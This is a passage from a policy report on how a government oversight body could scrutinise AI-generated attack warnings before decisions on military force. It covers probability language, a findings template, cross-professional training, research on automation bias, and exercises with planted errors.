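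People who object to using numbers can come to accept them. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that, between 2004 and 2011, put scores out of ten beside its probability words. Its members worried at first that the numbers would look like scientific measurements. The person who introduced the scores said that members got used to them and paid more attention to their judgements as a result.

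### The invented warning in words

On the American seven-point scale, the analyst's 85 per cent chance of attack is "very likely", and the technical members' corrected figure of 27 per cent is "unlikely", three steps lower. Ministers who opened the morning brief expecting a war would therefore learn that one probably wasn't coming.

"Unlikely" could mislead them in the other direction. Kent noticed that a 30 per cent chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "unlikely" makes it sound negligible. He suggested using a few more words. The body could write that an attack "is more likely not to happen than to happen, but the chance is about one in four, far higher than in a normal week".

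His worry has some experimental support. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers convey the probability more clearly than a recommendation. A minister told that an attack is "unlikely" may hear advice to do nothing, even if the chance is high enough to justify an alert. Numbers suit the body better because its job is to explain the evidence and leave the choice to ministers.

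Giving probabilities as numbers won't always make the body more credible. In the same experiments, when forecasters had judged an event unlikely, people thought better of those who had used a number instead of words if the event happened, but worse of them if it didn't. So the body might get more credit for having said "unlikely" if no attack came, and more blame if one did. It should not choose between words and numbers on that basis.

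A single term from the yardstick also cannot show how uncertain the 27 per cent is. The technical members' range of 1 to 68 per cent covers five of the seven American terms, from "almost no chance" to "likely".

### A score, a probability and an analyst's confidence

A model calculates its score on whatever scale its makers chose. If they squared every score and the alarm threshold, 0.85 would become 0.72, but the system would rank the days in the same order and set off the same alarms. The neighbour would be no more or less likely to attack, so the score alone cannot show how likely an attack is.

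The probability of an attack is a claim about how often an attack follows an alarm like this one. It depends on the base rate, which the score may leave out. Members can check it against what happened after many warnings, but a single attack or a quiet week can't prove it right or wrong.

An analyst's confidence describes how well supported the probability is and how far new information might move it. The chance of drawing a spade from a shuffled pack is 25 per cent, and a player can be highly confident in that figure because everyone knows what is in the pack. The 27 per cent chance of attack is nearly the same, but one more satellite image could double it or reduce it to almost nothing.

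The UK government has analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the situation is. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

The rule has not ended the confusion. A paper from about 2019 by the National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence staff, traced confidence levels to statistics, where they had described margins of error. It found that agencies still disagreed about what the levels meant, and that most assessments seemed to default to "moderate". The confusion arises partly because weak evidence affects both likelihood and confidence. The paper's example of a nonsensical statement was a low-confidence judgment that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. An analyst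 with such weak evidence should not be almost certain.

Machine learning adds to the confusion because engineers often call a model's score its "confidence". In the invented case, an engineer might say that the model is 85 per cent confident of an attack. An analyst who writes this down as "high confidence" presents an untested score as a favourable judgement of the evidence. A minister reading the brief could then believe that intelligence experts had examined the sources and found them strong.

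### A template for written findings

The body's report can keep score, probability and confidence separate by giving each its own sentence, in a fixed order. For the invented warning, the report might begin: "The software produced a score of 0.85, which is not a probability. We put the chance of an attack in the next seven days at about 27 per cent. Our confidence in that estimate is low."

The rest of the form would show the basis for those sentences, with separate rows for information and assumptions. Under UK government analytical standards, analysts should distinguish judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions, and ODNI has a similar rule.

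| Part of the finding | Entry for the invented warning |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the neighbour attack us within seven days of six o'clock this morning? |
| Model's score | 0.85, up from 0.30 yesterday. It ranks days by danger. The supplier of satellite images has changed since the last test. |
| Probability | About 27 per cent (unlikely, 20–45 per cent). Uncertainty about the base rate alone gives a range of 1 to 68 per cent. |
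| Confidence | Low. The base rate comes from one attack in 50 similar weeks, and nobody has tested the system with the new images. |
| Information | Three apparent signs of attack come from a single order for fuel. No report shows field hospitals moving forward. |
| Assumptions | The system makes errors as often with the new images as it did with the old ones. |
| Other explanations | The neighbour is holding an exercise, or is reacting to our call-up of reservists. |
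| What would change the estimate | Higher if ammunition and medical units move up. Lower if the neighbour has cancelled the fuel order. |
| Legal test | The evidence does not show that an attack is unavoidable. |
| Signatures | Who signed each entry, who disagreed and why, and any essential skill that was missing. |

The word from the yardstick and its range appear in brackets beside the number, because readers in the experiments used them when they were placed there. If the two statisticians disagree about the probability, the form should show both figures and the assumption behind the difference, not an average, since averaging 10 and 60 per cent gives 35 per cent, which neither of them believes.

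Because a new score arrives every six hours, the body may have to issue the form several times in a crisis. ODNI requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from the previous one, and the body should do the same. If the next score is 0.60, ministers need to know whether it changed because the neighbour pulled back some of its tanks or because clouds covered the depots.

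## How members and officers learn to work in one language

Agreed definitions and a fixed form let members write findings that ministers understand. But members also have to question one another, and the officers and officials they scrutinise, about problems that no form covers. A lawyer who has memorised the engineers' definition of "validation" may still not know what to ask when an engineer mentions that the satellite images now come from a different company.

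Nobody has tested a way to teach a shared language to an oversight body for decisions on force. But sociologists and historians have studied how scientists from different fields cooperate, and armed forces have about 50 years' experience of placing lawyers beside commanders.

### Learning to talk about a specialism

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a specialism competently with its practitioners without being able to practise it. Collins had spent about 30 years among physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. In a test reported in 2006, he and one of these physicists each wrote answers to seven questions about the field. Nine researchers read both sets without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't tell, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

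Collins was testing his own theory on himself, and few people have his experience. The test also measured only whether he could talk about the work, not whether he could do it, for example by repairing a detector. Similarly, a retired general might learn to discuss false alarms intelligently and still miss a mistake in the calculation. An oversight body therefore still needs its statistician after the other members have learned to talk about statistics.

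Collins and Evans think people acquire this ability through long conversation with specialists. Reading is not enough, because specialists seldom write down which results they distrust or which faults they see every week. When choosing members, a government should look for people who have already learned another field by working alongside its specialists. A statistician who has spent years with hospital doctors will probably learn from intelligence analysts faster than one who has worked only with other statisticians.

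Nobody has time to learn every field. But if each of the nine members in the illustrative body learned one field besides their own, each of the seven essential skills could have at least one informed outsider. A lawyer who had learned some statistics could recognise when a disagreement between the two statisticians affected the legal test.

### A limited shared vocabulary

The historian of science Peter Galison found that people can cooperate with much less shared understanding. In *Image and Logic* (1997), he studied physicists, engineers and instrument makers who worked together despite different aims and ideas. He compared their meeting points to trading zones, where two peoples exchange goods without agreeing on what the goods mean. Traders often develop a pidgin, a simplified language that covers only what they need for the exchange.

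One of his examples is wartime radar research in the United States. The physicist Julian Schwinger calculated how microwaves behave inside the metal pipes of a radar set, but the engineers had little use for his field equations, so he expressed his results as simple electrical circuits that would behave the same way. The engineers could then design equipment without understanding the theory.

A statistician on the oversight body could do something similar for a military planner. The planner can decide whether to recall troops from leave without using Bayes' rule, as long as they know that 18 of every 67 alarms like this one come before an attack.

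The planner may not know when the simplification stops being true, so the statistician should add that the figure of 18 holds only if about one week in 50 like this one comes before an attack. A recruiter can test candidates for this skill by asking them to explain a finding in two minutes to someone from another profession, then asking the listener what would make the finding wrong.

Members who serve for six years have time to learn another field through conversation. Ministers and most officers don't have that time, so a short list of terms and standard questions is more realistic for them.

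### Integrators as translators

Someone still has to notice when a simple statement no longer matches the software. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) assigns this work largely to integrators, who occupy a "sandwich position" between developers and users. The preprint, also called *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), describes their job as "balancing and translating between both groups and the machine".

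An integrator would have to explain practical needs and trade-offs as well as technical terms. Müller and colleagues cite a 2003 American experiment with planning software in which users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the software's flexible but complex method. In such a case, the integrator would have to tell the developers why officers under pressure want a single method, and tell the officers what they lose by using it.

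Failures can occur here even when the technology works. In March 2025 senior American officials discussed a coming attack in Yemen on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and accidentally included a journalist. One official's phone had stored the journalist's number under another person's name after suggesting a contact update. Nobody had broken the app's encryption. Müller and colleagues think well-trained integrators would have spotted the risk of using such phones for military plans.

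Integrators may keep quiet about risks because the users of these systems are ministers and generals, who can overrule an integrator or dismiss one who works as an outside consultant. Integrators also can't easily win the argument with test results, because a system with only a handful of users offers few chances to compare designs.

Müller and colleagues recommend mandatory induction training for integrators, and facilitated discussions between integrators and users while the system is being introduced and later maintained. They rely on examples and their own experience, and have not measured whether these steps work. Their recommendations are still sensible for an oversight body, especially as they find that many universities offer no relevant training. If integrators serve as advisers, the chair should hear from them before the senior officers speak, and they should be able to write to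 the chair without asking a superior.

A government will struggle to find people with enough experience. The same person can be a developer, an integrator and a user at different times, but Müller and colleagues note that usually only very experienced people belong to more than one group. A recruiter should ask candidates to describe a system they changed because of something a user told them, and a request they refused.

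### How lawyers came to advise commanders

Military lawyers are the best precedent for putting outside expertise into military decisions. For much of the twentieth century, most of them dealt with courts martial, contracts and soldiers' wills. In 1968 American soldiers killed hundreds of civilians at My Lai in Vietnam, and the army's inquiry found serious faults in how soldiers were taught the law of war. The US Defense Department set up a programme in 1974 to improve compliance with that law. In 1977 states adopted an addition to the Geneva Conventions that requires its parties to make legal advisers available to commanders when necessary. The United States has not ratified it, but in 1983 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told American commands to have lawyers review their plans.

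The lawyers knew the law, or could look it up, but they had to learn what a particular bomb does to a building, how staff officers write an order, and when in the planning process someone can still change it. If a lawyer objects to a target on the first day, the staff can look for another one, but the same objection at the final briefing may seem like an attempt to stop the operation. The US Army's law school began to teach "operational law" in the 1980s, and lawyers joined exercises and planning meetings.

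Evidence on whether commanders listened to military lawyers is mixed. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer during the 1991 Gulf War, later said that legal considerations had affected decisions at every level. In 2010 the legal scholar Laura Dickinson published a study based on interviews with more than 20 American military lawyers, many of whom had served in Iraq or Afghanistan. They described cases in which they had influenced commanders. She argued that such lawyers are most effective if they work closely with the troops, are committed to the rules, answer to a separate legal hierarchy and can help impose penalties. But her evidence came from the lawyers, who may be more likely to remember advice that commanders followed than advice they ignored.

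A British case shows how an organisation can lose good advice even after a commander accepts it. In March 2003 Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Mercer, the chief legal adviser to the British division in Iraq, objected after seeing prisoners hooded and in stress positions. The division's commander banned hooding, but some units that arrived later did not learn of the ban. That September an Iraqi hotel worker, Baha Mousa, died in British custody after soldiers hooded and beat him.

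The precedent is limited because a commander may be prosecuted for ignoring a lawyer, while a minister who ignores a statistician risks embarrassment at most. An oversight body could partly make up for this by requiring ministers to answer its objections in writing. Lawyers' access also depends on political support. In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the US Army and Air Force, and said he did not want them to be roadblocks to the president's orders.

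### Joint courses

Members should begin their training in a course with the planners, analysts and officials they will later question. A week might be enough to teach the limited vocabulary. Each profession would teach one session using the same invented warning. An analyst would explain how to count sources, and a lawyer what the facts had to prove. Everyone would also use the software and see it fail.

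Yee-Kuang Heng, in his brief for Erskine's collection, argues that governments should not let efforts to train better AI models overshadow the "upskilling" of human analysts through education. He wants courses on AI to draw on "futures literacy", the ability to imagine several ways events could develop. An analyst with this ability might respond to a high score by describing two other futures consistent with the same troop movements. Heng sees such education as complementing the challenge function he also recommends.

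A little knowledge of AI could make people rely on it too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually recommended an answer, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change theirs.

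Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI on a scale from 0 to 1. People with the lowest score had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent as the score increased, then fell to 16 per cent at the highest score. The researchers suggest that beginners learn enough to become confident but not enough to recognise the software's limits.

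The experiment compared people who already differed, and nobody took a course, so it doesn't prove that a short course would make officers more gullible. It also counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so a lower figure is not always better. The position of the peak is also uncertain. The raw averages peaked near the average respondent's score of about 0.22, but the published coefficients put the peak of the fitted curve at about 0.42, above most respondents' scores. Few people scored near the top of the scale, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

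For each extra aircraft that people identified correctly in five practice rounds, their chance of switching answers after AI advice fell by about one percentage point. This result may be more useful to a course designer, because it suggests that skill at the task may matter as well as knowledge of AI.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

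| Result | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was thoroughly tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The last two rows combine AI and human advisers. The cadets paid attention to how thorough the adviser's testing was, while the public hardly seemed to notice. An oversight body would want its members and officers to pay attention to testing as the cadets did.

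It is less clear how the cadets acquired it. They knew more about AI than the public did, but AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once Kahn and colleagues controlled for other differences. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The researchers say they can't prove that the cadets' training caused the difference. They also tested future junior officers on aircraft, not senior officers on a decision to go to war.

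The cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did. A course that only warns people about AI errors may therefore not reduce this problem, or may make it worse. At the end of the course, participants should assess a mix of sound and faulty warnings, and the teachers should count both the sound warnings they reject and the faulty ones they accept.

### Secondments

Members can start to acquire interactional expertise by spending time where officers and analysts work. After the joint course, each member might be posted to an intelligence team or a planning staff for two weeks a year, and an officer might join the oversight body's staff for several months.

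The member should watch ordinary work, including a quiet night shift. An engineer might see that analysts copy the software's score into a brief by hand because the two computers aren't connected. Nobody would have thought to mention this in a formal interview, but it could explain how a caveat gets left out of the brief.

Officers who return from the oversight body can explain to colleagues why its members ask for old test results or the names of sources. They may also become useful contacts in a crisis. To respect the body's independence rules, visiting members should not approve plans or write assessments, and seconded officers should not help judge their own unit's work.

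Members may become friends with the analysts they work with on secondment. An analyst is more likely to admit a doubt to someone they know, but a member may find it harder to criticise that analyst later. Splitting the secondments among several units would reduce this danger, though members would learn less about each unit.

### Shared case files

Members and officers then need examples to discuss together. A shared case file would contain the evidence from one past warning in the order people received it, along with the questions each profession asked and any misunderstandings that followed.

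The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 would make a good first case to study. A computer reported that the United States had launched a few nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false because he expected a real first strike to involve many more. Before reading what he did, an engineer and an officer could each write down their questions about the report. The engineer might ask what else the satellites could have detected, while the officer might ask why anyone would start a nuclear war with so few missiles. By comparing their questions, each can see what the other would have missed.

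Most files should describe ordinary cases, because famous ones have dramatic endings, and readers who know that Petrov was right to doubt the alarm may learn to distrust every alarm. The collection also needs cases where warnings were correct and cases where military exercises looked like invasions. Secret files are more realistic, but some files should be public so that advisers without a clearance can take part.

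The files would also preserve lessons after the people who learned them had left. A new member could read how a previous planner had misunderstood "validated", and a new commander could learn why a predecessor had banned a practice. Someone on the body's staff has to keep the files current and make sure each incoming unit reads the relevant ones, or a lesson could be lost, as the British ban on hooding was.

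### Regular exercises

Exercises show whether people can use the shared language when they are tired and short of time. The body could hold a half-day exercise every three months and a longer one every year, at least one of them starting at night without notice. Members should use the real secure telephones and forms, because a misunderstanding may come from a bad line or a form field too small for the caveat.

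Heng has suggested using role-playing games and fiction to teach officials about AI. In a game about a decision to use force, a lawyer could play the intelligence chief and an officer could play the sceptical minister, since people who have to defend someone else's judgement tend to find out which parts of it they don't understand.

Some exercises should exclude the AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, argues that overseers also lose skills they no longer practise. It recommends structured practice without the software, much as pilots must sometimes fly without the autopilot. It describes classic flight-simulator studies in which pilots made errors about 55 per cent of the time when they had the information to catch the automated system's mistake. Analysts could assess the same troop movements with and without an AI score, which would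 keep them in practice and show the body how the score affects their assessments.

The article also calls for democratic institutions to have more "bridge actors," people who can explain what a model does in terms relevant to public accountability. A legislator or parliamentary official could therefore join the annual exercise and try to explain the body's finding to colleagues who did not take part.

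### When fluency breeds conformity

People who learn the military's language may start to think like the people they are supposed to question. Carol Cohn described this danger in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). She had spent a year among American nuclear strategists, beginning with a summer workshop in 1984. At first their abstractions and acronyms shocked her. As she learned them, she began to enjoy using them and became less afraid of nuclear war.

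She had hoped that fluency would help her argue with the experts, but the better she spoke their language, the harder it became to express her own concerns. The language described what would happen to weapons in much more detail than what would happen to people. It had no real word for "peace", and the nearest term was "strategic stability", which referred to the balance between weapons. When she spoke ordinary English, the experts treated her as ignorant.

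The same could happen on an oversight body. A member who once asked how many people would die in a strike might learn to ask about "collateral damage estimates" instead. After a few months, the member might discuss whether the estimate was accurate and forget to ask whether that many deaths would be acceptable. The legal scholar David Kennedy raised a related concern about military lawyers in *Of War and Law* (2006), arguing that once soldiers and humanitarians share the language of law, they can use it to justify violence and to avoid feeling responsible for it.

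Cohn's account is a careful description by one observer in an unusual setting. It doesn't show how often people who become fluent stop objecting, or whether the language or their new colleagues changed them. Mercer, a military lawyer, knew the army well and still objected to what he saw, which is some evidence that people can be fluent and still object. He also had the law of war, a standard from outside the army's own vocabulary.

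A body could keep some of its advisers from picking up the military's language. A casualty researcher or ethicist might skip the joint course and the secondments but read every draft finding in exercises and peacetime reviews. If this reader asked what "degrading launch capacity" meant, the writer would have to answer in ordinary words. The writer might then state in the draft that the strike would destroy 12 launchers and probably kill some of the 300 people who live beside them.

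Cohn's experience suggests that the experts would ignore an outsider who worked alone. The body should therefore pair the outside reader with a member fluent in the experts' language, who must put the reader's question to the officers without translating it into jargon. This member can tell when an officer has avoided the question, and the reader can spot what both of them have stopped noticing. Since outsiders gradually pick up the language too, the body should replace the reader about every two years.

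It can also look for the change that Cohn described. Before the joint course, members could write down the ten questions they would most want to ask before a war, then do the same a year later without seeing the first list. If the questions about deaths, alternatives and aftermath had disappeared, they should discuss why. Some members may have dropped those questions because they received good answers, and others because they learned that asking them sounds naive.

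### Testing the mix with planted errors

The body can test whether its members understand each other with an exercise file that contains deliberate mistakes. A small team outside the body would write the file and keep a list of the errors. One error might be a score presented as a percentage, and another might be a single intercepted order that appears as three reports. The errors should cover every essential skill, and the file should also contain many sound statements so that members can't assume everything is wrong. The team must keep these files out of real intelligence systems, where an invented report could cause a crisis.

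Suppose a ministry gives two panels the same file, which contains 20 planted errors. Panel A includes an analyst and a regional specialist, while panel B consists mostly of engineers. Panel A finds 14 errors and panel B finds 9. This result doesn't yet show that panel A is better or that the ministry should copy it.

In the pattern most favourable to panel A, it found all nine of panel B's errors and five more. Only those five distinguish the panels. If the panels were equally good, each of the five would be as likely to go to one panel as to the other, like a coin toss. The chance that all five would go to the same panel is:

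2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 ≈ 6%

Researchers usually want this figure below 5 per cent before they rule out luck, though that threshold is a convention. Any other overlap makes the evidence weaker. For example, if panel B found two errors that panel A missed, then panel A must have found seven that panel B missed. Equally good panels would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 per cent of the time.

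The evidence is also weaker if the panels read different files with 20 similar errors each. One of two equally good panels would then find at least five more errors than the other about 20 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent confidence interval for panel A's advantage runs from about −5 to +50 percentage points, so panel A could be far better or slightly worse.

The count also leaves out false alarms. Suppose the file contained 80 sound statements, and panel A objected to 30 of them while panel B objected to four. Panel A would have made 44 objections, 14 of them right (32 per cent), and panel B would have made 13, nine of them right (69 per cent). Ministers might reasonably prefer panel B because its objections were usually right.

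More errors would reduce the role of luck. If the true rates were 70 and 45 per cent, the ministry would have roughly a four in five chance of detecting the difference using separate files with about 60 errors each. This assumes that finding one error doesn't help a panel find the next.

However, even with 1,000 errors, the test would compare only these two groups of people. Panel A may have done better because of one excellent analyst or a good chair. To test the mix of professions, the ministry needs several panels of each kind, with qualified people assigned at random. A small country may not have enough qualified people for this, and should then use the results to guide training, not as proof that one mix is best.

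A further step would measure what members know separately from how well they communicate. Before discussion, each member of panel A would write down the errors they had noticed. If these notes together contained 18 of the 20 errors but the written finding contained only 14, members had noticed four errors but failed to persuade the others or make themselves understood, so more practice together might help. If the notes contained only those 14, nobody had noticed the other six, and the body might need different knowledge or different members.

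### Signs of failure

Planted errors can reveal a problem only on the days when the body holds an exercise. Between exercises, the chair and the staff should watch for these signs:

- Only the statisticians ask about numbers, and only the lawyers ask about the law.
- New members stop asking what words mean after their first few meetings, but can't explain those words in private.
- Errors in members' private notes regularly fail to reach the written findings.
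- The integrator talks freely to the staff but says little when a general is in the room.
- The outside reader's questions receive answers in jargon, or no answer at all.
- Officers send polished presentations and refuse to let members see the drafts or talk to junior analysts.
- Officers consult the body only after the staff has settled on one plan.
- Members object to nearly every warning in the exercises, or to almost none.
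- The same misunderstanding appears in two case files a year apart.
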